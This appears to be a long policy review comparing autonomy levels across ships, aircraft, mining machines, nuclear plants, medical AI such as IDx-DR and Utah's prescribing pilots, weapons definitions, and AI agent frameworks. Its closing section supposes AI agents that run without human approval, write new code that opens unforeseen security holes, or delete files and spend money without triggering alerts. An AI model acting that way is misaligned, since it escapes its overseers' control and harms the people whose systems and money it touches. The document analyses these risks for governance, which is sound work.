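This list mixes two criteria. Degrees two and three differ in whether anyone is on board, while degree four depends on who makes the decisions and does not specify whether anyone is on board or watching from shore. A ship could also operate at more than one degree during a single voyage, so its degree was not a very stable label.

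IMO's *International Code of Safety for Maritime Autonomous Surface Ships* (2026), known as the MASS Code, uses "modes of operation" in its definitions instead of degrees. Each function of the ship is either autonomous or remotely operated, with or without people on board, and the mode can change between phases of the voyage. The code therefore keeps both of the distinctions behind the degrees but no longer combines them in one number. It also divides a "control action" into the same four functions as Parasuraman, Sheridan and Wickens's model.

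This is an improvement for assessors because the description of a mode must identify which functions are autonomous, whether a person or software performs each one, who supervises it and where that supervisor is. A ship certified under the code also carries a record that includes a "task allocation summary". Anyone checking an owner's claim that a ship is autonomous should ask for that summary first.

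The code uses "autonomous" to describe processes or equipment that, under specified conditions, determine control actions without human intervention. It defines a "maritime autonomous surface ship" more loosely, as a ship that can operate independently of human interaction "to a varying degree", and it covers remotely operated functions as well as autonomous ones. A ship steered entirely from an office can therefore be a maritime autonomous surface ship without having any autonomous functions. IMO's press announcement, *New international framework will regulate ships* (2026), blurs this distinction by applying the definition of autonomous equipment to the whole ship. Adding conventional automation brings a ship under the code only if autonomous or remotely operated technology supplements or replaces work that the crew on board would otherwise do.

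### The master stays

Every ship under the code has one human master at any time, who is responsible for its safe operation in every mode. The master may work from a remote operations centre, but should be on board if anyone else is. The master must approve a voyage plan, or any change to one, before the navigation system uses it. People must be able to override the system immediately, through controls that are simple to operate and independent of it.

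The code goes further and expects the responsible crew and remote operators to be "always" able and prepared to take over autonomous functions. A ship that leaves the conditions it was approved for must also enter a predefined fallback state, which must not harm people or other ships. The nearest road equivalent is the UN's ADSF-1 feature, but the ship's fallback person may be hundreds of kilometres away.

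The code therefore does not cover a fully autonomous ship in the everyday sense, with nobody standing by. The phrase still appears in project names. IMO's *Report of the Maritime Safety Committee on Its 111th Session* (2026) mentions Japan's MEGURI 2040 Fully Autonomous Ship Project, whose current trials use four vessels and two remote operations centres. To classify one of those vessels, an assessor would need to know whether the people in the centres steer it, give advice or only watch.

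### What the MASS Code's status is now

IMO's safety committee adopted the code at its session of 13 to 22 May 2026, and it took effect on 1 July. The U.S. Coast Guard's *Adoption of the International Code* (2026) reports that it "entered into force as a non-mandatory code". It applies to cargo ships covered by the SOLAS convention, the main treaty on ship safety, but not to passenger ships, warships or high-speed cargo craft. Governments can use the code where they find the existing rules impracticable or insufficient for a ship it covers, but the existing mandatory rules continue to apply.

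IMO plans to adopt a binding version by 1 July 2030 and bring it into force on 1 January 2032. Several delegations called that timetable unrealistic and suggested 2036. Their doubts look reasonable, because the binding code is supposed to draw on a trial period, and in May the working group ran out of time to discuss how to run it. The committee deferred that discussion to its December 2026 session. Although the MASS Code is voluntary for now, a certificate under it is much better evidence than an owner's announcement, because it shows that a flag state, or an organization it recognizes, has surveyed the ship against the code.

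### Aircraft: a level for the AI, not for the aeroplane

The European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) classifies AI-based systems by their relationship with the person who uses them. In a paper for a conference of Asian and Pacific aviation authorities, EASA (2026) lists four levels:

- At Level 0 the AI gathers and analyses information, with no direct contact with a user and no link to decisions.
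- At Level 1 it supports a person who is gathering information, analysing it or making a decision.
- At Level 2 it takes decisions or actions automatically under human oversight.
- Level 3, "advanced automation", covers operations with "limited or no real-time human end-user intervention".

The split within Level 3 comes from EASA's draft guidance of June 2026. *When the Co-Pilot Is an Algorithm* (2026), a blog post that summarises the draft's opening chapters, explains that at 3A a person safeguards the system from a distance and can step in when alerted, while at 3B no human is involved. The post also describes two replacements for a watching pilot: "remote oversight", in which a person responds to alerts, and "delegated oversight", in which a separate system does the job of a watchful human.

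With delegated oversight, an aircraft system at level 3B could operate without people and still be under external control in ISO/IEC's sense, because it is supervised by an independent overseer, much as a warehouse robot takes orders from a fleet computer. The absence of a user also doesn't settle who is responsible for the result. EASA suggests that aviation authorities ask applicants who "remains responsible" for a decision under advanced automation, which implies that the level alone doesn't determine this.

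An assessor can also go wrong at the low end of the scale. EASA's levels apply only to AI, so they do not cover a conventional autopilot whose engineers wrote every rule by hand. Suppose the bridge drone uses a trained model to pick out possible cracks but flies its route with hand-written software. The model helps the engineer decide where to look more closely, so it is at Level 1. The software that flies the drone along the spans unsupervised has no EASA level. A buyer who read "Level 1" on the data sheet might wrongly assume that a person pilots the drone.

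EASA's work on binding rules doesn't yet cover Level 3. Its first proposal, NPA 2025-07, came out on 10 November 2025 and deals with Levels 1 and 2, according to Unmanned Airspace's *EASA opens consultation on AI in aviation* (2025). EASA planned a second proposal for 2026 to add the general framework to the rules for each part of aviation. EASA's *Artificial intelligence trustworthiness*, the terms of reference for the whole task, is based on an earlier concept paper that stopped at Level 2. The June draft that covers Level 3 is non-binding guidance, so a manufacturer that advertises an "EASA Level 3" product is applying a draft category to itself. EASA (2026) invited comments on the draft until 12 August.

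### Mines, farms and building sites

ISO 17757, the safety standard for autonomous earth-moving and mining machines, classifies machines as autonomous or semi-autonomous instead of grading them by level. An autonomous machine is intended to perform all the safety-critical and working functions of its defined operation without an operator throughout its normal working cycle. A semi-autonomous machine does so for part of the cycle and needs an operator's active control for the rest.

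A driverless haul truck that collects ore, drives to the crusher, tips its load and returns is an autonomous machine under this standard, even if a dispatcher chooses the crusher. If an operator had to back it up to the crusher by remote control each time, it would be semi-autonomous. The truck works in a designated zone, and the mine uses a gate and radio tags to control which people and vehicles may enter, much as a metro uses platform doors.

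EU Regulation 2023/1230, the machinery regulation, creates a legal category called "autonomous mobile machinery". Such machinery has a mode in which it ensures all its essential safety functions, within its travel and working areas, without an operator's permanent interaction. The category could cover a farm robot or a warehouse truck as well as mining equipment. The regulation applies from 20 January 2027, so in December 2026 the older machinery directive still governs new products.

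Where relevant, such a machine must also have a "supervisory function", which lets a remote supervisor receive information and warnings from it and order it only to stop, start or move to a safe position. The machine must not be able to operate unless this function is active. This supervision is expressly not continuous, much like that of Germany's technical supervisor for driverless cars. A farmer who gets an alert while doing something else might be supervising the robot under the regulation, though not in the way that a driver supervises a Level 2 car. A description of a machine that mentions "human supervision" should therefore specify whether the person watches all the time or waits for an alert.

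### Nuclear plants

The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission set out "notional" levels in its 2023 strategic plan for AI. Level 0 is for activities that don't use AI. At Level 1, AI provides insights that don't affect the safety or control of the plant. At Level 2, it makes recommendations that could affect them, and a person vets and carries out each one. At Level 3, the software decides and operates under human oversight. Level 4 is "fully autonomous", with software responsible for operation, control and adaptation without relying on human intervention or oversight.

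This scale measures both the machine's role and the stakes. Both rise from Level 1 to Level 2, so an AI that only optimises office paperwork stays at Level 1 however little anyone checks it. That suits a regulator deciding where to focus its attention, and the commission drew up the levels to prepare for applications it might receive. They aren't licence categories, and a Level 4 entry in the plan doesn't mean that a reactor is allowed to operate at that level.

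### An unattended train and a crewless ship

Suppose a small container ship has nobody on board, and an officer on shore steers it through cameras and a satellite link. Under IMO's old scheme, it is at degree three. It looks only slightly less autonomous than a GOA4 metro train, because its number is just one lower and neither has staff on board.

The officer ashore makes every change of the ship's course, whereas a computer drives the metro train and its controllers don't drive anything on an uneventful day. If both offices stopped responding, the train could continue until something happened that needed a person, such as a stop for an obstacle. The ship would have to enter its fallback state because nobody would be steering it.

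Equal numbers are no safer. Compare the same ship with a driverless train at GOA3:

| Question | Train, GOA3 | Ship, degree three |
|---|---|---|
| Does anyone from the operator work on board? | Yes, an attendant | No |
| Who controls speed and direction? | The computer and the signalling system | The officer on shore |
| Who looks out for obstacles? | The system | The officer, through cameras |
| Who deals with a fire? | The attendant | The officer, using equipment on the ship |

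The ship and the train are both rated "three" on their own scales, although the ship has fewer people on board and the train needs far less human driving. If the ship were a car, J3016 would treat the officer as a remote driver, and the car would be at Level 0 if no driving automation were switched on.

The MASS Code describes the ship better than degree three did, as a vessel with remotely operated navigation and no persons on board. If the owner later installs software that avoids collisions by itself, the description changes only for that function, which becomes autonomous. Under the older system of degrees, people could disagree about whether the ship had moved from degree three to degree four.

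### The top categories compared

Only two of the schemes below call their top category "fully autonomous". IMO wrote one for a review of its treaties, and the US nuclear regulator wrote the other for planning, so neither gives an operator permission to do anything.

| Scheme | Top category | What it leaves to people | Standing in December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rail, IEC 62290-1 and IEC 62267 | GOA4, "unattended train operation" | Emergencies, from the control centre; in Britain, also authorising a restart after an obstacle stop | Technical standards in everyday use on metros |
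| Ships, IMO's degrees of 2018 | Degree four, "fully autonomous" ship | Not stated | Absent from the MASS Code's definitions |
| Ships, MASS Code | None; single functions can be "autonomous" | A master who is responsible, approves the voyage plan and can intervene | Voluntary since 1 July 2026 |
| Aircraft, EASA | Level 3B, within "advanced automation" | No part in the operation; a separate system may oversee it | Draft guidance |
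| Mining, ISO 17757 | "Autonomous machine" | Assigning the work and controlling entry to the zone | Voluntary standard |
| Machinery, EU Regulation 2023/1230 | "Autonomous mobile machinery" | Responding to alerts; stopping, starting or moving the machine to safety | Applies from 20 January 2027 |
| Nuclear, US regulator's plan | Level 4, "fully autonomous" | Nothing in the function concerned | Planning category only |

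## Classifying medical devices and weapons by who decides

The classification of both medical devices and weapons depends mostly on who makes the decision that could hurt someone, and much less on who carries it out. A surgical robot can make every cut in an operation and still rank low for autonomy, because a surgeon at a console directs each movement. Software that reads photographs of the eye counts as autonomous if it makes the diagnosis, even though it never touches the patient. Under the main US definition for weapons, a missile that steers itself for 20 km towards a ship the launch crew picked is less autonomous than a deck gun that picks its own targets.

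### Three medical scales

In a single operation, different parties can perform the four functions in IEC TR 60601-4-1, the IEC's 2017 report on medical equipment. When a robot mills bone for a knee implant, for example, software generates the options, the surgeon selects a plan, the robot executes it, and the surgeon monitors the milling with a foot on the stop pedal. The report is guidance, so a maker can't be approved under it.

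The American Medical Association (AMA) sorts software by the work it does for a physician. Its classes belong to the code set that American doctors use for billing, which is why they say so much about what the doctor still has to do:

| Class | What the software does | What the physician does |
|---|---|---|
| Assistive | Detects relevant data without analysing it | Interprets the data and reports |
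| Augmentative | Analyses or measures the data | Interprets the result and reports |
| Autonomous, level I | Draws a conclusion and offers options | Acts to put an option into effect |
| Autonomous, level II | Starts the diagnosis or treatment, with an alert and a chance to override | Overrides it if necessary, and sometimes has to act |
| Autonomous, level III | Starts the diagnosis or treatment | Has to take the initiative to contest it |

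The three autonomous levels roughly follow steps 5, 6 and 7 of Sheridan and Verplank's scale. At step 5 the computer waits for approval, at step 6 it allows time for a veto, and at step 7 it acts without waiting. The term "autonomous" therefore covers even Level I software, which can't treat anyone until a physician acts.

For surgical robots, most writers use the six levels that Yang and colleagues proposed in *Science Robotics* in 2017. At Level 0 the robot only follows the surgeon's movements. At Level 1 it also assists, for example by keeping an instrument out of a forbidden area. At Level 2 it performs a task that the surgeon starts, such as a row of stitches. At Level 3 it works out strategies, and the surgeon selects or approves one. At Level 4 it makes medical decisions under a doctor's supervision, and at Level 5 it needs no human.

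The level names resemble SAE's, which can mislead readers. Level 3 is "conditional" on both scales, but a Level 3 car drives itself and alerts a person to take over when it can't continue, while a Level 3 surgical robot needs a person's decision before it begins.

In a 2024 review, Lee and colleagues used Yang's scale to classify 49 surgical robots that the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) had cleared from 2015 to 2023. They placed 42 at Level 1, four at Level 2 and three at Level 3. Laboratory systems have since gone further. In 2025 a team led from Johns Hopkins University reported that a robot had performed 17 steps of gallbladder removal, including clipping and cutting, on eight organs taken from pigs, with no surgeon guiding the instruments. The organs did not bleed or move with breathing, as they would in a living patient.

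### An eye test without an eye doctor

Diagnostic systems reached the autonomous class before surgical ones did. Diabetes can cause retinopathy, damage to the retina that is treatable if found in time. In 2018, Abràmoff and colleagues published the pivotal trial of IDx-DR, which checks only whether a person with diabetes has more than mild retinopathy. Its output is either a referral to an eye specialist or advice to test again in 12 months.

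The trial enrolled 900 people with diabetes and no previous diagnosis of retinopathy at ten American primary care sites. Ordinary clinic staff took the photographs after brief training. A specialist reading centre assessed the same patients from better images, without seeing the software's results. The investigators set minimums in advance of 85 percent for sensitivity (the share of diseased patients the system detects) and 82.5 percent for specificity (the share of healthy patients it correctly identifies as healthy). The system reached 87.2 and 90.7 percent after an adjustment for how the trial recruited patients.

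The software detected the disease in 173 of the 198 patients who had it and missed 25. It also flagged 65 of the 621 who didn't have it, so about 73 percent of its referrals were correct. A wrong referral leads to an unnecessary visit to a specialist. A miss is more serious because it may delay diagnosis by a year, which is why the 12-month retest matters.

The FDA authorised the system in April 2018, the first time it had let a device give a screening decision with no clinician interpreting the image. Competing systems followed from 2020. A later randomised trial, ACCESS, focused more on whether the software gets people screened than on its accuracy. Among 164 young people with diabetes, everyone offered the automatic test completed an eye exam within six months, compared with 22 percent of those referred to an eye specialist in the usual way.

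AMA policy is that developers of autonomous clinical AI should accept liability for its misdiagnoses. Britain's driverless-car law is based on the same reasoning and moves responsibility to a company once nobody in the car is making driving decisions.

### The Utah acne pilot, stage by stage

Screening software refers people to a doctor, whereas the app in a pilot that Utah launched in autumn 2026 can prescribe treatment itself. Bruce (2026), in *Utah approves 1st AI pilot to issue initial prescriptions*, reported the state's approval on 5 October for an AI from Nolla Health to write first prescriptions for acne.

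In the Utah pilot, an adult fills in a questionnaire and scans their face from five angles. ASCO AI in Oncology's *Utah Pilot Tests AI-Issued Initial Prescriptions* (2026) reports that the system can only choose among preapproved treatment pathways. It offers no oral drugs and doesn't cover severe acne. In the IEC report's terms, people generated the options in advance and the software selects one.

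Doctors' involvement shrinks over three stages. The details below come from the company's own account, quoted in ABC News' *Medical company announces program for 'AI-powered prescriptions' in Utah* (2026), and the last column applies the AMA's classes:

| Stage | Patients | What physicians do | Closest AMA class |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | First 100 | Two approve every prescription before the patient gets it | Autonomous, level I |
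| 2 | Up to 500 | One reviews every case afterwards, at least weekly | Autonomous, level III |
| 3 | No number given | One reviews a 10 percent sample each month, plus every side effect or escalated case | Autonomous, level III |

Published accounts differ on the timing of the reviews. Bruce describes weekly samples in the last stage, while ASCO AI in Oncology describes daily reviews in stage 2 and weekly samples in stage 3. The company's safety protocol is the text to check for the schedule, because the state's agreement incorporates it.

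On any of these accounts, the important change comes between stages 1 and 2, when the software starts deciding on prescriptions without waiting for a physician's approval. A physician finds out later, too late to intervene, so nobody is supervising in the narrow sense. The app skips level II because it goes straight from approval by a physician to review afterward, with no period in which a physician could veto a prescription before it goes out.

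Stages 2 and 3 have the same class, although a mistake is much less likely to be noticed in stage 3. Suppose the app writes 200 prescriptions in a month and two are wrong. In stage 2, a physician reviews every case and could catch both. In stage 3, the physician reviews a random 10 percent sample, which has only about a 19 percent chance of including at least one of them. Side effects trigger their own review, so the errors most likely to be missed are those that cause none, such as prescribing acne cream for a rash that isn't acne.

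To move up a stage, Nolla needs 95 percent agreement with physicians, no serious adverse events and the state's written consent. Before starting, the company had already reported agreement above 96 percent in real cases, slightly more than the first condition requires. The Utah Department of Commerce set stricter figures for another pilot, run by Legion, which needs more than 98 percent agreement over its first 250 requests and more than 99 percent over the next 1,000. But a mistake by Legion can do more harm than a wrong acne cream, because Legion renews prescriptions for patients whose crises can include mania or suicidality.

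The term "state-approved" can also mislead. The Utah Department of Commerce's *Agreement Between the Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy* (2026) grants 12 months of relief from certain state rules and expressly does not endorse the technology. Nolla may not use its terms of service to disclaim liability for harm that the AI's outputs cause. Utah also cannot waive federal law. Law professor Sara Gerke told ASCO AI in Oncology that the pilot leaves open whether the app is a medical device needing FDA review, and whether software may prescribe at all.

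Doctors have objected to this approach. Utah's first such pilot, with the company Doctronic, lets an AI renew prescriptions for 192 drugs, according to Stanford Health Policy's *Utah Steps into Autonomous AI Medicine with Prescription Renewal Pilot Program*. Hooper Lundy's *Utah Medical Board Challenges State's Regulatory Sandbox Program* reports that the state's medical licensing board sent a letter in April 2026 urging officials to suspend the pilot. Eleven of the board's 14 members signed it, according to the state's reply, the Utah Department of Commerce's *DOPL and OAIP Response to Board Concerns* (2026).

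### "Select and engage"

The definition of autonomous weapons most often adopted or disputed elsewhere comes from the US Department of Defense's Directive 3000.09, issued in 2012 and revised in January 2023. The 2023 edition has three categories.

Once switched on, an autonomous weapon system can "select and engage targets without further intervention by an operator" (quoted in DefenseScoop, 2023). An operator-supervised system is an autonomous weapon whose operator can stop an attack. A semi-autonomous weapon engages only targets, or specific groups of targets, that an operator has selected. The revision dropped the word "human" before "operator" (Human Rights Watch, 2023), but this changes little because the directive defines an operator as a person.

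Engaging a target means using force against it. Selecting a target means deciding to hit that specific target or group of targets. Finding a target does not count as selecting it, so a semi-autonomous weapon may search for targets, track and rank them, and steer itself to impact, provided a person chose what to hit. Just Security's *The Pentagon’s Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don’t Need an Overhaul*, an analysis from July 2026, gives the example of the Israeli Harpy drone, which dates from the early 1990s and finds and destroys enemy radar transmitters. Its crew chooses where to send it but not which radar it hits, so it arguably meets the definition of an autonomous weapon.

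The boundary is least clear for groups of targets. The directive's examples include a particular formation of enemy tanks. Just Security describes a brigade that launches a swarm of drones at such a formation 20 minutes after a scout spots it. By the time the drones arrive, the tanks have scattered for cover. If the drones then find and attack them one by one, it is unclear whether the commander or the drones selected those tanks. The drones probably did, once they had to identify which tanks belonged to the group, but the directive doesn't settle the question.

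A weapon may also be able to do more than its users let it do. Anduril's Altius drones can reportedly carry out a whole mission alone, and the company has advertised an "operator on the loop", meaning someone who can intervene. But in 2023 its chief executive described an operator who makes the final decision on every target. The directive defines autonomous weapons by what they can do and semi-autonomous ones by what they are intended to do, so the same drone can fit both definitions. Just Security gives weight to what the military authorises, which is how the Pentagon's categories seem to work in practice. An assessor should still find out whether a software lock or only a standing order keeps the operator in charge, since an order can be changed quickly.

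After a strike, people may still dispute whether a human controlled the weapon. A 2021 UN report described Turkish-made Kargu-2 drones in Libya attacking without a data link to their operators, and some analysts called them fully autonomous. The manufacturer says a human operator carries out the drone's strikes.

### The Red Cross and other definitions

The International Committee of the Red Cross defines autonomous weapons as those that select and apply force to targets without human intervention. It explains that after a person activates such a weapon, it strikes when its sensors match something nearby to a general "target profile", so the user doesn't choose the specific target or know exactly when and where the force will land.

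By that test, a land mine is a crude autonomous weapon, but the US directive excludes mines. It also excludes cyber weapons, as CSIS's *DOD Is Updating Its Decade-Old Autonomous Weapons Policy, but Confusion Remains Widespread* notes.

| Weapon | Who selects the target? | Directive 3000.09, 2023 | Red Cross |
|---|---|---|---|
| Homing missile fired at a chosen ship | Operator | Semi-autonomous | Not autonomous |
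| Altius, with a person approving each attack | Operator | Semi-autonomous as used | Not autonomous as used |
| Altius, if it attacked unless stopped | Drone | Operator-supervised autonomous | Autonomous |
| Harpy | Drone | Arguably autonomous | Autonomous |
| Land mine | Mine, by its trigger | Excluded | Autonomous |

China has proposed a far narrower definition in UN talks. Its list of features includes no human control at any point in the task, no way to stop the weapon once it starts, and the ability to learn and expand its own functions. Hardly any existing weapon has all of these features, so a government could support a ban on weapons defined this way and keep everything in its arsenal.

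States have discussed autonomous weapons since 2014 under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, where they decide by consensus. The UN set 2026 as the target for a binding treaty. In July 2026 Just Security reported that the main goals remained unmet, partly because states couldn't agree on what they were regulating. The expert group's working text describes a system that can identify or select a target and engage it without human intervention in those tasks. The group was due to report to the convention's review conference in November 2026. Until states adopt a definition, a manufacturer's claim to use an "internationally agreed" one is doubtful unless the manufacturer can produce the final document.

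### What "appropriate levels of human judgment" requires

US policy does not require a "human in the loop", a person who approves each attack, according to Horowitz (2025) in *Autonomous Weapon Systems*. Horowitz had overseen the policy at the Pentagon. Officials often say the requirement exists, but CSIS also says the phrase appears nowhere in the policy.

The directive requires that commanders and operators can exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment" over the use of force. The judgment can come before the weapon detects a target. When a warship's crew switches on a gun that shoots down incoming missiles, they have judged that there is a threat, and they decide which directions the gun covers and when to turn it off. No one approves the individual shots, because there may be only seconds to fire. The Department of Defense's 2012 text allowed human-supervised weapons to defend crewed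 ships and bases against such attacks, but not to select people as targets.

For most other autonomous weapons, senior officials must approve the project before development and again before use. The 2023 edition widened the exceptions. Breaking Defense reported that operator-supervised weapons protecting uncrewed vehicles no longer need this approval if they target equipment rather than people.

In a 2016 statement, the US mission to the UN defended the vagueness of "appropriate" by arguing that the right amount of judgment varies with the situation. The right amount does differ between a gun at sea and a drone over a city, but the vagueness also means that an outsider can't use the phrase to show that a weapon fails the policy.

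### Whether to ban them

The Red Cross and Human Rights Watch would each ban only some of the weapons their definitions cover. The Red Cross wants to prohibit autonomous weapons that target people and those whose effects users can't sufficiently predict. It would restrict the rest by type of target, area, duration and supervision, so the ship's gun could still be allowed. Human Rights Watch calls for a treaty that both prohibits and regulates autonomous weapons.

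Supporters of a ban object that no person decides whom the weapon attacks. The laws of war require an attacker to tell soldiers from civilians and to weigh expected civilian harm against military advantage. Supporters think a person has to make those judgments about the actual people in front of the weapon, and that a soldier trying to surrender may not fit any profile. They also think it is ethically wrong to let a sensor reading trigger a death, however accurate the sensor. Responsibility is a further concern, because a commander whose weapon hits a bus can truthfully say they did not choose it as a target.

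Opponents of a ban reply that the laws of war already apply, and that a commander who sends a weapon into waters known to hold only enemy warships has made the judgment those laws require. They also expect better sensors to save civilians. The White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026) makes that case for military AI generally, and adds that America's competitors use such systems with little regard for human oversight. A country that obeyed a ban might therefore face enemies that still used autonomous weapons.

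The two sides disagree most about whether a judgment made in advance about a kind of target in a certain place is enough. It often will be for ships in open water, but it is much harder to defend in a town, where people come and go after the launch. The Red Cross's limits on area and duration address this problem. The worry about cheating is harder to resolve, because an inspector couldn't tell by examining an Altius whether next month's orders would still require an operator to approve each attack.

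### What changed in 2026

President Trump signed the White House memorandum on 5 June, according to the Council on Foreign Relations. It gave the Pentagon 90 days to update Directive 3000.09 and ordered annual reviews after that. The deadline fell on 3 September, so citations of the directive should now give the edition. The memorandum doesn't redefine autonomous weapons, but it requires military AI to be controllable, meaning that people can monitor it and "take corrective action as needed". A strict reading of that requirement would be difficult to meet for a weapon that nobody can recall after launch, while a loose reading would allow the correction to be a software fix before the next launch.

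In June the Senate Armed Services Committee approved a draft defence bill that would write the directive's review into law, according to the Arms Control Association's *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules* (2026). Covered systems would have to let human operators supervise them and intervene or end an attack. If the final law keeps this requirement, the autonomous weapons it covers would have to be at least operator-supervised. The draft would also forbid using AI or autonomy for any decision to launch or detonate a nuclear weapon. The bill has no legal force unless Congress passes it.

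Suppliers' terms became a public issue in February, when the Pentagon and the AI company Anthropic fell out over the use of its model Claude. The Next Web's *Trump signs memo putting ‘most advanced AI’ into military hands* reports that the government blacklisted the company as a supply chain risk after it refused to allow Claude to be used in "autonomous weapons" or mass surveillance. Just Security describes the weapons dispute as one over "fully autonomous weapons", but the directive has no category with that name. The term rules out using Claude in a ship's missile defences if it covers every autonomous weapon, but not if it covers only unsupervised ones. A contract that restricts such uses should specify which weapons it covers.

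In response, the White House memorandum limited suppliers' power. Agencies must ensure that no company can disable a military AI system or prevent its use. As far as the law allows, they must also end contracts with companies that repeatedly act against the policy. Waivers last a year at most. A company can still decline to sell a model, but it can't count on being able to switch it off later if it thinks the military is using it unacceptably.

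The Pentagon's demand for such weapons is growing. Vincent (2026), in *Internal Pentagon memo sets near-term deadlines to firm up Autonomous Warfare Command*, reported on plans for a new command two months after Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth proposed it. Regardless of the command's name, a drone it flies is semi-autonomous under the 2023 directive if an operator selects every target.

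## Classifying AI agents

J3016's driving levels describe a single job, and the standard lists what that job includes. An AI agent's tasks depend on what its user asks for. The same coding agent might fix a bug and later move a company's customer records to a new server. An assessor therefore has no fixed list of tasks to compare with what the agent does by itself.

The agent's operating conditions are just as hard to specify in advance. A driverless taxi company chooses which city and weather its cars will drive in before it carries a passenger, whereas an agent meets many of its conditions as it opens web pages and calls other programs. *Accelerating the Adoption of Software and AI Agent Identity and Authorization* (Booth, Fisher and colleagues, 2026), a draft paper from the US standards institute NIST, asks how to give an agent only the access it needs when its required actions "might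 not be fully predictable when deployed". The same uncertainty makes it hard to define an agent's operational design domain.

Under J3016, a car's maker can assign its level from the design, which works because the design stays the same between updates. An AI agent's permissions can change within a minute, since a user can connect it to a payment account or turn off its requests for approval without telling the maker. Agents also differ from cars in their fallback options. A driverless taxi can usually pull over, but an agent that stops halfway through moving customer records may leave them split between two servers.

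### The driving scale, adapted

Kasirzadeh and Gabriel (2025), in *Characterizing AI Agents for Alignment and Governance*, think the SAE scale can still be useful if adapted. Their version runs from A.0, where the agent acts only as its principal (whoever directs it, usually a person) dictates, to A.5, where it performs "all tasks without oversight or control". At A.2 the principal must be ready to take control at any time. At A.3 the agent does most tasks alone but needs input on critical decisions, and at A.4 it does everything alone in certain circumstances.

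Where the agent levels refer to "all tasks" and "certain circumstances", J3016 refers to the dynamic driving task and the operational design domain. An agent's assessor has to decide which tasks and circumstances count, and that choice affects the level assigned. Kasirzadeh and Gabriel put AlphaGo, the program that plays the board game Go, at A.3 because people start and end its games and deal with technical problems. If its task were only choosing moves, it would belong at a higher level.

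They don't rely on autonomy alone, however. They add three more scales from 0 to 5:

- Efficacy is how much the agent can change in its surroundings, and how much those surroundings matter.
- Goal complexity runs from a single direct goal to goals that the agent generates for itself, which is close to what ISO/IEC 22989 means by autonomy.
- Generality runs from one speciality to every kind of human cognitive task.

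The efficacy score comes from a grid that is equivalent to adding points for an agent's impact and its environment. An agent gets 1, 2 or 3 points for constrained, intermediate or comprehensive impact. It gets no extra points in a simulation, one if it affects the world through people and two if it acts physically. A robot with constrained impact therefore scores 3, the same as a program with intermediate impact that acts through people. An agent that can only observe scores 0 in every environment.

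Software agents don't fit this grid well. An agent can delete a live database without a person carrying out the deletion, yet it isn't a robot and the database isn't a simulation. Kasirzadeh and Gabriel had this difficulty with Claude 3.5 Sonnet, a 2024 Anthropic model. They scored it as acting mainly through people but noted that its tools let it act more directly.

| System | Autonomy | Efficacy | Goal complexity | Generality |
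|---|---|---|---|---|
| AlphaGo | 3 | 1 | 2 | 1 |
| ChatGPT-3.5, chat only | 2 | 2 | 3 | 3 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet, with tools | 3 | 3 | 4 | 3 |
| Waymo driverless car | 4 | 4 | 4 | 2 |

Kasirzadeh and Gabriel report an agent's four scores separately, which shows differences that the autonomy score alone would hide. For example, AlphaGo and Claude 3.5 Sonnet have the same autonomy score, but only Claude could send an email to the wrong person. They also warn that adding tools or memory to a model, or using it in a new setting, can change its profile. A profile therefore applies to one deployment, and a maker can't quote it for everything built on the same model.

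### Five roles for the user

*Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents* (Feng, McDonald and Zhang, 2025) defines autonomy as the extent to which a developer designs an agent to operate without user involvement. It names each level after the role left to the user. To show that the level is a design choice, the paper illustrates every level with the same model, tools and user request, which is for help understanding the economic impact of generative AI in the United States since 2022.

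| Level | User's role | What happens to the request | User's control |
|---|---|---|---|
| L1 | Operator | The user plans and does the research; the agent suggests searches and summarises reports on demand | Full control of the work |
| L2 | Collaborator | The agent drafts a plan, the user edits it, and they divide the work | Can take over any part at any time |
| L3 | Consultant | The agent plans and does the work, and asks the user about sources and direction | Can pause it and request changes, but may be unable to take over |
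| L4 | Approver | The agent works alone, but asks for a password or confirmation of the report's format | Answers when the agent is stuck or needs consent |
| L5 | Observer | The agent delivers a finished report | Can read the logs and press an emergency off-switch |

In this scheme, a fully autonomous agent is one at L5. It makes every decision, and the user can shut it down but not otherwise correct it.

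Feng and colleagues distinguish autonomy from agency, which they describe as the capacity to form an intention and carry it out. Agency depends partly on the agent's tools. An agent that can use only a calculator has little agency, but it may have high autonomy if it works through figures all day in the background. A powerful agent that keeps asking for feedback has high agency but low autonomy.

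The same role name can mean different things on different scales. *Defining AI Agents* (2026), a compendium of definitions, includes an earlier scale by Morris and colleagues in which the AI is a "consultant" at level 2 and helps only when a person invokes it. In Feng's scheme, the user is the consultant, at level 3, and the agent leads. *TrustX Agent Risk Classification Framework (ARC)* (2026), a method for sorting companies' in-house agents by risk, adopts Feng's five levels but gives the L5 user only the ability to monitor. It omits the off-switch, which is important to anyone responsible for the agent.

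Feng and colleagues define the user as whoever issues the initial request, which can be another AI agent. An L4 agent whose approver is a second agent may run all day without a person approving anything, so an assessor should check who the approver is when an agent is classified as L4.

Feng and colleagues propose "autonomy certificates" to make the levels checkable. An outside body would certify the highest level at which an agent may operate with a given model, set of tools and environment. A new tool could invalidate the certificate, and the developer would have to renew it. That suits agents better than a permanent rating, but a user who adds tools every week would add them faster than the certificate could be renewed, even with the quicker process they suggest for minor changes.

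A deeper problem is that their proposed test partly measures skill, which they set out to keep separate from autonomy. The tester first runs the agent alone on a set of tasks and rates it L5 if it reaches a chosen success rate. Otherwise, the tester adds approvals, then advice, then closer collaboration until the agent succeeds. An agent that never consults a user but fails half its tasks has high autonomy by their definition, because it operates without user involvement. Yet it would fail the first round and receive a lower level than a competent agent.

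### The case against building fully autonomous agents

Another scheme looks at the software and asks how much of the program's course the AI model controls. Mitchell, Ghosh and colleagues (2025), in *Fully Autonomous AI Agents Should Not be Developed*, adapt five levels from earlier work:

1. The model produces output that has no effect on what the program does next.
2. The model chooses between paths that people wrote.
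3. The model chooses which function to run and with what inputs.
4. The model decides which steps to take and whether to continue.
5. The model "creates & executes new code", which makes it a fully autonomous agent.

The argument against the top level is that more can go wrong as people give up more control. At the first four levels, developers control the code available to the agent and can, for example, block it from contacting outsiders. An agent that writes its own code can create a security hole that no developer foresaw. Small errors can compound over many steps, and an agent with a person's access to a computer can delete files or spend money without triggering an alert.

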